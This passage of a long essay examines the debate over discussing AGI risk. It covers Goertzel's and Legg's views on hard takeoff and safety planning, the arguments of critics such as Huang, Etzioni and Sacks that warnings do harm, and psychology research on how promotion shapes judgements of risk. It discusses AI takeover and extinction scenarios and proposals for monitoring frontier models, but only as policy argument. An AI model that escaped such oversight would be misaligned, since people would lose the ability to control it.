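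The third and fourth premises seemed unproven to him. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but did not know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely until a system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent person, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. He had no strong sense of what would happen after a hard takeoff if the AGI seemed friendly but had not been proven so. The outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

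Goertzel still wrote that AGI was a potential existential risk and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. He objected that the Institute's supporters had shown that something terrible was possible and then spoken as if they had shown it was likely.

Goertzel (2015) made the same complaint about Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name. He added that nobody could know much about the first AGIs, so nobody could make especially confident claims about their risks. This uncertainty also counts against optimism. In the second dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said he had a strong intuition that OpenCog would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but admitted he could rationally argue only that this was plausible.

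He also doubted that anyone could provide the proof of safety that the Scary Idea required. A proof about a real machine would rely on current physics, which scientists may revise. Nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a mathematically precise goal. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computation to be practical.

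If nobody can ever prove that an AGI is safe, a rule against building one without proof is a permanent ban. Goertzel thought such a ban would do harm, because AGI could cure diseases and help protect people from other dangerous technologies. Some of his critics had compared building AGI without being certain it was safe to committing the Holocaust. He replied that people who avoided building beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns were "killing my grandma".

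His alternative was a plan in four steps. Researchers would build early-stage systems, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers. They would study both the thinking and the ethics of these systems empirically. They would then try to develop a solid theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from the results. Finally, humanity would decide collectively what to do next. It might go ahead with a superhuman AI capable of a hard takeoff, pause AGI development because of the risks, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep AGI and other technologies from going wrong.

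The plan is attractive because people would make the most important decision with far better evidence than anyone had in 2010, and they could still choose to stop. But it works only if the early systems are safe to build. Goertzel noted that anyone who accepts the Scary Idea will object that an early system might undergo a hard takeoff before the study is finished. The plan therefore depends on his rejection of the third premise. It also assumes that people can learn something about the ethics of a superhuman machine by studying those of an artificial toddler, which researchers could not confirm until someone had built a superhuman machine.

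In 2012, Goertzel gave Muehlhauser another reason against halting work. He said that in a modern democratic society, a rough intuition is often enough to start even a large project, but banning someone else's project takes either an ironclad argument or "a lot of hysteria". This is a fair description of how such societies behave, but it does not settle who should have to prove their case when a project might kill people who never agreed to it.

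Goertzel has kept most of these opinions. He wrote in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, that his main answer was not new. He argued that people cannot be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but that this doesn't mean everybody will die. He dismissed the premise about random minds as irrelevant because he expected developers to create "mind children" that start with some version of human values. By then he thought halting development was nearly impossible.

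In 2026, Goertzel told the podcast host Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, that he expected a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months of human-level AGI. He still saw no rational way to estimate the probability of doom and, when pressed, offered π percent. Shapira asked whether he would use a dial that halved the time to every research breakthrough. Goertzel said he would, because it would speed up groups like his own as well as the big companies, and he thought he could reach AGI first.

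Like Wang, he still compares making AGI safe to raising a child, but he thinks design matters too. He wants developers to build compassion into an AGI's goals from the start, because he is not convinced that an AGI that began with bad values would probably acquire good ones.

His view has changed most on the fourth step of the 2010 plan. He told Shapira that a benevolent, democratic world government setting the pace of AGI for the common good was a pleasant idea for science fiction, and that he did not see how geopolitics would produce one in the next few years. Without something like it, it is hard to see who would make the collective decision his plan relied on.

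### Legg's proposal to fund several teams

In 2009, before he co-founded DeepMind, Legg suggested that the Institute act as a parent organisation, something like a venture capital company for AGI. It would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones, while developing general ideas about AGI safety in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. His impression was that the Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct system, had any hope of being safe. He compared relying on one such project to betting on a single, highly constrained horse, and thought it would almost certainly fail.

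Legg took a middle position. Like Muehlhauser, he wanted some safety work from the beginning and expected safety to take priority before anyone finished an AGI. Like Wang and Littman, he thought the detailed work needed a real design. In Littman's terms, engineers would start on the airbags once they could see roughly what the car would look like.

The plan needs a visible sign of serious progress, so that people know when to switch. The parent organisation must also have the power to redirect a team that is close to success and would probably rather carry on. It can secure that power most easily when it first provides the money, but it would have no such power over rival teams it did not fund.

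The plan also needs enough time after the signal. Suppose a team is three years from completing an AGI when the parent organisation notices its progress, and making the design safe will take five years. The team must pause for two years or finish an unsafe machine. If earlier background research has cut the safety work to three years, no pause is necessary. How much general research to do early therefore depends on how much warning people expect to get.

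Legg's own forecasts implied a fair amount of warning. At the end of 2011, he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, mostly learned for itself. He thought 2025 was the most likely date for human-level AGI, and his average estimate was 2028. If the proto-AGI served as the warning, researchers would have roughly five to eight years to make a design safe.

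Legg had described a more frightening possibility on 31 October 2009, in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s powerful desktop computers would be widely available, and researchers would have strong learning algorithms and a fair understanding of how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would be working on brain-like AGI. Some would show promising results and get access to supercomputers about a thousand times faster than the desktop machines. There would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

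In this scenario, the signal might come too late to be useful, because the promising result that should make a team turn to safety also gets the team a much faster computer. Wood thought that superintelligence might then appear suddenly. A reader replied that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, and "possibly too late".

### Unsolved problems and public discussion

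Even if Wang and Littman were right that nobody in 2010 could do useful technical work on making AGI safe, it does not follow that researchers should have kept quiet about the danger. Geologists cannot prevent earthquakes, but they can still tell people where the fault lines are. Unlike earthquakes, AGI had never been observed, which is a reason to state the danger with less confidence. The argument for waiting to mention the danger also needs the premise that talking about an unsolved problem is useless or harmful.

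None of these researchers argued that people should keep quiet because the problem was unsolved. Wang called AGI safety an important issue and debated it in public, but he objected to asking other researchers to slow down. Littman said in the interview quoted by Yampolskiy that "raising awareness and scoping out possibilities is fine". *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* (Polhemus, 2015) reports that he dismissed superintelligent machines enslaving or destroying humanity as "purely science fiction" and said that fear must not dominate the conversation. But he welcomed open discussion, partly as a way to counter opposition to AI. He had said elsewhere that society was already aware enough of the risks, and that people lacked the technical understanding to evaluate them. Legg gave his Halloween talk in the same year as his funding proposal.

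Goertzel came closest to wanting silence. He wrote that the Scary Idea would be harmful if more people believed it, and he was glad that few did. But he also thanked the Institute in 2010 for bringing such ideas to the attention of futurists, and in 2012 for raising difficult issues "in the public eye". He thought the claim that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone was unsupported, but he was willing to say on his public blog that it might. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he went further and called fear-mongering a danger, but that argument is about the effects of warnings and does not depend on how well anyone understands AGI.

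The case for waiting gives founders good reasons to be modest when they raise money. They should not promise that a particular method will make AGI safe, or quote a probability of disaster as if someone had measured it. But the case for waiting gives them no reason to leave out the danger. Goertzel's plan ends with a public decision, which might be to pause, and people cannot decide sensibly if nobody has told them about the risk. Under Legg's plan, a team may have to turn from capabilities to safety just when its work looks most valuable, and investors would need to know this before funding it.

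## The case that public warnings do harm

Someone could know exactly how dangerous AGI is and still think that warning the public makes matters worse. Similarly, a banker who finds that her bank is short of cash may keep quiet because an announcement would start a run and ruin the bank. This argument is about the effects of speaking, so knowing more about AGI would not settle it. Most people who make it also think the warnings are exaggerated, and the two objections need to be considered separately.

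### Frightening away money and engineers

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power most of the AI industry. In January 2026 he said on the *No Priors* podcast that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with a "doomer narrative" about the end of the world. According to TechSpot, he argued that when "90% of the messaging" is pessimistic, it scares people away from investments that would make AI safer, more productive and more useful. He also said it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the pessimists or the optimists entirely.

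This argument works only if additional investment improves safety enough to offset the danger from the added capability. That is plausible for some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so its developer has a commercial reason to spend money on reliability. Developers have less commercial reason to work on controlling a machine more intelligent than people, because customers may not notice until very late that control is missing. If extra money goes mostly into capability, as Soares complained that existing money did, it mainly shortens the time left for safety research.

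Huang also has to assume that warnings do not change how developers spend their money. Suppose developers spend 5% of their funding on safety, and warnings then cut that funding by a fifth. Safety spending stays level if the share rises to 6.25%, and grows if the share rises further. The two founders in the earlier example raised less money because they explained the danger, but they secured a safety budget.

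In May, Huang argued that warnings could reduce the supply of engineers as well as money. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports his view that those who warn of an AI apocalypse mean to help but that their predictions will backfire. He said they will have done harm if they persuade graduates not to become software engineers and the United States then needs more engineers than ever. He supported guard rails on AI, but called it "ridiculous" to scare people into believing that AI will threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

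The forecast about jobs would cause the shortage of engineers that he describes. Students who hear that AI will write all the software have a reason to study something else, but hearing that people may lose control of AI may make them want to work on the problem, as Hibbard predicted in 2012. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's thousands of recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He is not a neutral source, and his evidence covers only people who chose to work for an AI company, so it doesn't show how many others the warnings put off.

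By July, Huang was making a different argument. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and says that scaring workers and companies away from using AI is the greater danger. That comparison works only if the warnings are false, so anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility will reject it, though they could still accept what he said in January about investment.

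### Forgetting the benefits

In 2016, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained in *MIT Technology Review* about news coverage of long-term AI risks and blamed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for much of it. He wrote that "doom-and-gloom predictions" often ignore what AI could do to prevent medical errors and car accidents. If such predictions turn people against AI, patients and drivers who could have lived may die. Goertzel had made much the same point about his grandmother.

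The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that Bostrom expected people to put AI to joyful use if they could control it. They compare Etzioni's argument to telling nuclear engineers who study meltdowns that they have forgotten about cheap electricity.

The comparison defends the engineers well, but someone on Etzioni's side could also use it to argue that warnings do harm. Even if the engineers are right about meltdowns, their warnings might frighten the public into burning more coal, whose smoke also kills people. Dafoe and Russell showed that people who warn about AI can keep its benefits in mind, but only polls and experiments on the public can show whether the audience does too.

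A speaker can mention both benefits and risks, but talk of benefits can weaken a warning by leaving readers with the impression that the danger is under control. Amodei opens his two 2026 essays on slowing AI development with the diseases he hopes AI will cure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports much of what Amodei proposes, finds this the most frustrating thing about the essays. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out very well if everyone does their job.

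Most of the 2016 exchange was about surveys. Etzioni had asked fellows of the AAAI when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that he received 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. Nobody expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen. Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

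But Etzioni had asked the researchers about dates, not about a threat. Russell, who was very worried, had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years". The survey that Bostrom relied on, which the Future of Humanity Institute identifies as Müller and Bostrom (2014), did include a question about harm. One of the groups polled was the 100 most-cited AI researchers. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied from this group saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Because that figure combines the two answers, it does not show how many feared extinction, but it is far better evidence of researchers' fears than the answers to Etzioni's question. Claims meant to calm the public need evidence too, and Etzioni's went well beyond what his survey showed.

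*MIT Technology Review* printed Etzioni's response, dated 2 November 2016, below Dafoe and Russell's reply. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. On the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time will tell", and he did not address the comparison with nuclear power. According to notes posted as *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he later listed signs that would show AGI was coming soon, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. He seems to have objected only to raising the alarm before such signs appeared.

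### Warnings as advertising

Calling a technology dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats the seller's claims but treats them as bad news. Vinsel (2021), in *You're Doing It Wrong*, thinks it is mostly good that so many people now write about the problems of technology, but he objects to how some of them do it. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is extraordinarily good at making people buy things, and Doctorow calls this the "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta controls people's minds supports what Zuckerberg tells investors.

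The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, makes the same complaint about AGI. It argues that AI companies attract investment by saying that AGI is close, and that warnings about extinction help them by making flawed systems look all-powerful. It quotes OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do. The Institute calls the result a Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it.

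It also argues that such warnings feed an arms race. If AI is that dangerous, the United States has a reason to keep it from China, and the Institute thinks this reasoning is behind increasingly aggressive export controls. Amodei makes a similar argument in his second essay. He wants democracies to slow AI down but rejects a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In his first essay, he called for coordinating with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

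Criti-hype is a fault only when the hype is false, and critics who call recent AI systems powerful are describing them correctly. To argue that AI companies were exaggerating, the AI Now Institute cited a 2025 AAAI survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. AI systems have become much more capable since then. In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its model Claude had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were worried enough to set up an emergency review group (VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

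Even a true warning can draw money and talent into building AGI. A rich person who first hears of AGI as something that could kill everyone also learns that some serious people believe it can be built. That person might pay for safety research, as Tallinn did, or might fund a company trying to build AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI. The 2011 LessWrong thread listed attracting money and talent as an advantage of speaking openly, but this could also benefit the people who wanted to build AGI.

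How much a warning advertises AGI depends on what its audience already knows. Researchers building AGI already know it may be possible, so Muehlhauser's plan to persuade a few of them privately carried little risk of attracting rivals. A television audience in 2005 would have learned much more from a warning than one in 2026, when anyone can try the products. If warnings ever attracted rivals, they probably did so most while the field was small and most people thought AGI was science fiction, which is when Hibbard wanted experts to warn a mass audience.

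### Opposite predictions about investment

Huang wants more investment in AI and expects warnings to reduce it. The AI Now Institute expects warnings to increase investment, which it thinks entrenches a few companies. An opponent of warnings therefore cannot simply add the two complaints together, because a change in total investment that made one more serious would make the other less so.

Warnings could have both effects, on different audiences. A pension fund that wants a steady return, or a hospital choosing software, may take a warning as a sign of future lawsuits. A venture capitalist expects most investments to fail and hopes one will pay for the rest, so a technology powerful enough to threaten humanity may sound like that one. A government may see a possible weapon. A warning could therefore raise or lower total investment.

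Even if the total stayed the same, the money would come from different people. If cautious investors leave and bold ones replace them, developers will depend on owners who care less about the danger. Neither Huang nor the AI Now Institute describes this harm, but it may be more serious than a modest change in the total. It is avoidable, though. In the example of the two founders, the four investors who stayed after the warning had accepted the safety terms in the charter. Without such terms, the investors who stay are more likely to be people who ignore the warning. The size of each effect depends on what real investors do.

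### The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics argue that AI companies issue warnings to benefit themselves. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. On 14 October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when companies get regulation to work for them instead of for the public. Sacks was answering a post in which Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains the accusation that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which then shut out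 startups and open-source models.

Sacks repeated the charge on 30 November 2026, when Amodei published his outline of a law for frontier AI, the most capable systems. Amodei wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government to have the power to block training or releases. Sacks answered that these were fixed costs that big laboratories could absorb but the makers of small custom models could not.

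The reasoning about fixed costs is sound but incomplete. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million spends half. But a startup pays nothing if the law does not cover it, so the burden on startups depends on where the law sets its threshold. Sacks objected to a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model. He said that leading models used about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If leading models need less computing than he thinks, the threshold is closer to the frontier than he claims.

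In October, Sacks had conceded that some ideas in a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". His post appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He feared that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, which could happen if computing keeps getting cheaper and the bill's threshold stays the same. Congress could raise the threshold over time, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that people can download and strip of their guard rails, so exempting them has a drawback.

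Amodei also rejects protection from lawsuits and a federal law that overrides stricter state laws, both of which a company trying to capture its regulator would want. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability. In September, Sacks had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily if they wished, but to stop asking for an approval process that would supersede product liability (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei's outline keeps product liability, though he denies that liability alone is enough. According to Lawfare, he has also repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not at the frontier.

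All this weakens the charge but doesn't refute it. A rule that slows every company may help whichever one is ahead. Karpf wrote in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf wrote that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the share offering. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Sacrifices are better evidence of sincerity than essays, although six weeks is a short delay.

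Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's motives, but they draw opposite conclusions about regulation. Sacks would leave safety to the companies, product liability and market pressure. Karpf does not trust the AI industry to restrain itself and wants oversight backed by serious government penalties. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

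### The interests of everyone else

Huang has called rival chief executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted", because they are "advocating for themselves". He was advocating for himself too, since Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI and sells more chips if companies adopt AI without fear. It also loses sales when the government restricts exports. According to TechSpot, Nvidia and Anthropic clashed in May 2025 over whether to tighten limits on exporting advanced AI technology to countries such as China, as Anthropic wanted.

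Sacks is a venture capitalist, and venture capitalists make their money from startups, the companies he says regulation would hurt. Anthropic's defenders have interests too. When the investor Reid Hoffman praised the company as "one of the good guys" in October 2025, he was a partner at Greylock, which he said had invested in it (Fortune (2025)).

Charities that raise donations by warning of danger deal in much smaller sums but may depend on them more. If people stopped worrying about AGI, Nvidia could still sell chips, while a charity devoted to AGI safety might have to close. Such a charity also does best if donors think the danger is very serious but solvable by its own programme, since donors have little reason to fund work on a trivial or hopeless problem. The Singularity Institute's appeal for Friendly AI described the danger this way. But its income in 2004 was so small that inventing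 a danger would have gained it little. Yudkowsky's low pay is evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

Some people warn about AI against their own financial interests. VandeHei and Allen summarise reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees may be mistaken, but greed does not explain their warnings, since any who own shares could lose a great deal if training stopped.

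### What a speaker's interest proves

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and its developer then warns that it is. If the developer would give this warning 90% of the time whether or not the system was dangerous, the warning is no evidence of danger, and her estimate should stay at 10%. If it would instead warn about 90% of dangerous systems but only 30% of safe ones, then out of 100 such systems it would warn about nine of the 10 dangerous ones and 27 of the 90 safe ones. Nine of those 36 warnings would be correct, so her estimate should rise to 25%.

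The developer's interest in warning can therefore make its warnings worthless as evidence, but it gives her no reason to lower her estimate below 10%. Likewise, if Huang would call for calm whatever the facts were, his call is not evidence that AI is either safe or dangerous.

This calculation applies when a listener has only the speaker's word. If she can check the claim herself, or trust someone else to check it, the speaker's motives matter much less. Cryptographers can examine an attack on encryption, and economists can estimate what a regulation would cost a startup. Outsiders find it much harder to check what a company says about a model it has not released, so the company's interests matter most in that case.

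Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside AI companies would help with this. Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and works with Anthropic. Amodei compares such monitoring to bank regulation, but Karpf objects that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can punish banks. Evaluators without that power could not make a company act on a warning, but they could tell the public whether the warning was true if they were independent and had enough access.

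## Whether promotion that omits risks makes people believe what they wish

The case for discussing AI risks early assumes that omitting them from promotion, as Hibbard accused experts of doing, changes what people believe. This could mean that people who hear only about benefits will judge the risks to be lower, or that promoters come to believe their own account. Both claims are part of the assumption, and each needs its own evidence.

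Only some of this would be wishful thinking. People may underrate the risks of AGI because they want it to succeed, but also because they have heard nothing about the risks, or because a general liking for the technology affects every judgement they make about it. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in their research review *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, insist that an over-optimistic forecast is evidence of wishful thinking only if wanting the outcome caused the optimism.

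### Judging risk from an overall feeling

Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that the more beneficial people think a technology is, the less risky they think it is. People tend to rate vaccines and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and food additives as dangerous and not very useful. Actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are both dangerous and useless.

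Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed an explanation based on "affect", the psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. Someone rating the risk of nuclear power could think through the possible accidents, but it is quicker to answer from an overall feeling about nuclear power. If they rate its benefits from the same feeling, anything that improves the feeling will raise the benefit rating and lower the risk rating.

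In the first of two experiments, 54 psychology students in Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 things, including cars, pesticides and eating beef. About half of them had roughly five seconds for each rating, which left little time for analysis. For a typical item, the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit was −0.37 among the hurried students and −0.12 among the rest. The difference was smaller when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student instead (−0.45 against −0.33).

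The second experiment is closer to promotional talk. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated everything again. Each student got only one kind of text, which presented the benefits as high, the benefits as low, the risks as high or the risks as low. The high-benefit text on nuclear power, for example, praised it for needing no imported oil and offering almost unlimited electricity, and did not mention safety.

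For all three technologies, students who read about high benefits lowered their average rating of the risks. Reading about risk also changed how students rated benefits. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, they lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02. Individual responses varied a lot. Counting each student and technology separately, the rating that the text did not address moved as predicted in 34% of cases, moved the other way in 22% and stayed the same in 44%. One reason is that only half of the texts moved the rating they did address in the intended direction.

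Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain and got much the same result. Texts about high benefits cut the average rating of risk by 0.62 points. Texts about high risks cut the rating of benefits by 1.01 points, and texts about low risks raised it by 0.74. Texts about low benefits did not make the technologies look riskier, though they were expected to.

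That failure affects how large the effect of promotion appears. People who read that the benefits were low also rated the risks slightly lower afterwards, by 0.14 points. Some of the 0.62 may therefore come from rating the same thing twice, or from reading any text that leaves danger out. The study had no group that read nothing for comparison. Measured against the low-benefit readers, praise for the benefits accounts for about half a point. Efendic and colleagues also caution that nobody has shown that feeling is the cause. People may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

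The researchers told the Oregon students in the instructions that each technology also had risks (or benefits) that the text would not cover. People who watch a television interview usually get no such notice, so real promotion could have a stronger effect. But they also hear from other people, and a shift measured within minutes may not last a week.

### Tests with AI as the subject

Surveys find the same pattern for AI. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 1,100 people in Germany rated statements about what AI might do, and the correlation between judged risk and judged benefit across statements was −0.52. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) reports correlations of −0.50 for a Chinese sample and −0.34 for a German one, though the German result fell just short of statistical significance. These correlations don't show that praise for AI makes people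 worry less about it. Respondents may have considered each use separately and concluded that AI weapons are dangerous and useless while AI that detects tumours is safe and useful.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closer to a real test. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, some saw five about present harms such as bias, some saw five about benefits alone, and a control group saw none. Comparing the benefits group with the control group would show whether good news about AI leads people to judge its risks as lower. But Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, and the statistical tests in their article concern the extinction headlines. They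 have published their data, so someone else could make the comparison.

The best evidence that one-sided promotion lowers judged risk therefore comes from other technologies. It probably carries over to AGI, and may have applied especially well in 2005, when the field was young and few people had any opinion about it. In Oregon, the texts worked less often for nuclear power than for natural gas, perhaps because students already had firm opinions about nuclear power.

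### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Wishful thinking in the strict sense is harder to find. In the first experiments of Bar-Hillel and Budescu's *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), people looked at a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and estimated the probability of drawing one colour at random. Their estimates were no higher when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money.

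Later experiments in the series used more lifelike events. People read about two rivals, such as two firms bidding for a contract. An imaginary stake in one of them made no difference to their estimates, and a ticket for a $75 lottery made a small difference. In another experiment, people estimated the chance that the Dow Jones share index would move by 20 points or more in a week. A lottery ticket that depended on the result had no effect on their estimates. But the researchers had also offered $20 for the most accurate answer, which may have suppressed any bias.

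Krizan and Windschitl looked for every experiment that had varied how much people wanted an outcome they could not control. They found 17 reports, and the results depended on what people were asked. When experimenters asked people to predict which card or light would come up, people were clearly more likely to predict the outcome they wanted, with an odds ratio of 2.26. At that ratio, if 40% of people predict a card when it would lose them money, about 60% predict it when it would win them money. When experimenters asked how likely the outcome was, wanting it had no effect on average. For lifelike events, wanting an outcome raised people's estimates of its probability by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but the results varied widely between studies.

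In games of chance, people's preferences tended to affect their predictions most when the odds were even and they had only their preference to break the tie. In lifelike contests, preferences may affect predictions only when people have some evidence they can interpret hopefully. In one experiment in the review, people stood to win $15 if a particular contestant won. The money made them more optimistic only if they had first learned that the contestant they were judging had won the opening round.

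By these standards, AGI around 2010 was a likely subject for wishful thinking. Nobody could calculate the odds, and demonstrations of unfinished systems gave people plenty of evidence they could interpret hopefully. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people restrain their hopes when they expect to find out whether they were right. A forecast about AGI could go untested for decades, unlike a prediction about a card draw, which is tested in seconds. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence compelling for other kinds of motivated reasoning, such as calling an argument weak because its conclusion is unwelcome. But applying any of this to AGI is extrapolation, because none of the experiments they reviewed was about a distant technology.

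### Investors and researchers

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers with little at stake. A professional investor can take weeks over a decision, pay people to look for problems and lose a lot by being wrong. These differences may not remove the bias. Krizan and Windschitl found a similar effect on predictions whether or not experimenters encouraged accuracy, though they had too few studies to be sure. They also cite a 1997 study of professional investment managers, who tended to expect the outcomes they preferred. The study didn't manipulate those preferences, so the managers may have come to prefer what they already expected.

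In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), AI experts and the public both tended to judge the riskier uses of AI as less beneficial. But the experts gave risk less weight in their overall opinions, possibly because they were more familiar with the technology.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, most of them academic researchers. 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual term for the argument about intermediate goals that Muehlhauser had put to Wang, or had only heard of it. Those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Silence about the risks could produce this pattern, but it could also arise because worried researchers seek out the literature.

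To find out how investors respond to a pitch for AGI, a researcher would have to give them pitches that were identical except for a passage on the risks, then record what they believed and how much they invested.

### Founders and their promises

A founder's optimism is harder to study than a bystander's, because people who want something work for it, which makes it more likely to happen. For example, a runner who wants to win trains harder. Krizan and Windschitl excluded such cases for this reason.

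Founders are nevertheless more optimistic than this can easily explain. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chances of success at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten. Respondents were less optimistic about other businesses like their own, and the poorly prepared were as confident as the rest. But the survey does not show that seeking money makes founders optimistic. Optimists may be more likely to start businesses, and Goertzel may have been confident in OpenCog before he looked for an investor.

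Experiments on legal disputes give better evidence that a role can change beliefs. In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave participants the same account of a lawsuit, made some of them plaintiffs and others defendants, and paid them for accurately predicting what a judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted higher awards than the defendants. The gap was much smaller when people learned their role only after reading the case, so those who knew it beforehand seem to have read the evidence in light of what they would have to argue. People who promote AGI are in a similar position when they read evidence about its risks, and so were the Singularity Institute's staff, who had to argue the opposite case.

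A promise can also commit people who never believed it. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a "promise-requirement cycle" in the sociology of expectations, the study of how forecasts about a technology shape the work on it. Researchers promise a capability to win money and attention. Once funders accept the promise, it becomes a requirement for the researchers, and rivals have to match it or explain why they cannot.

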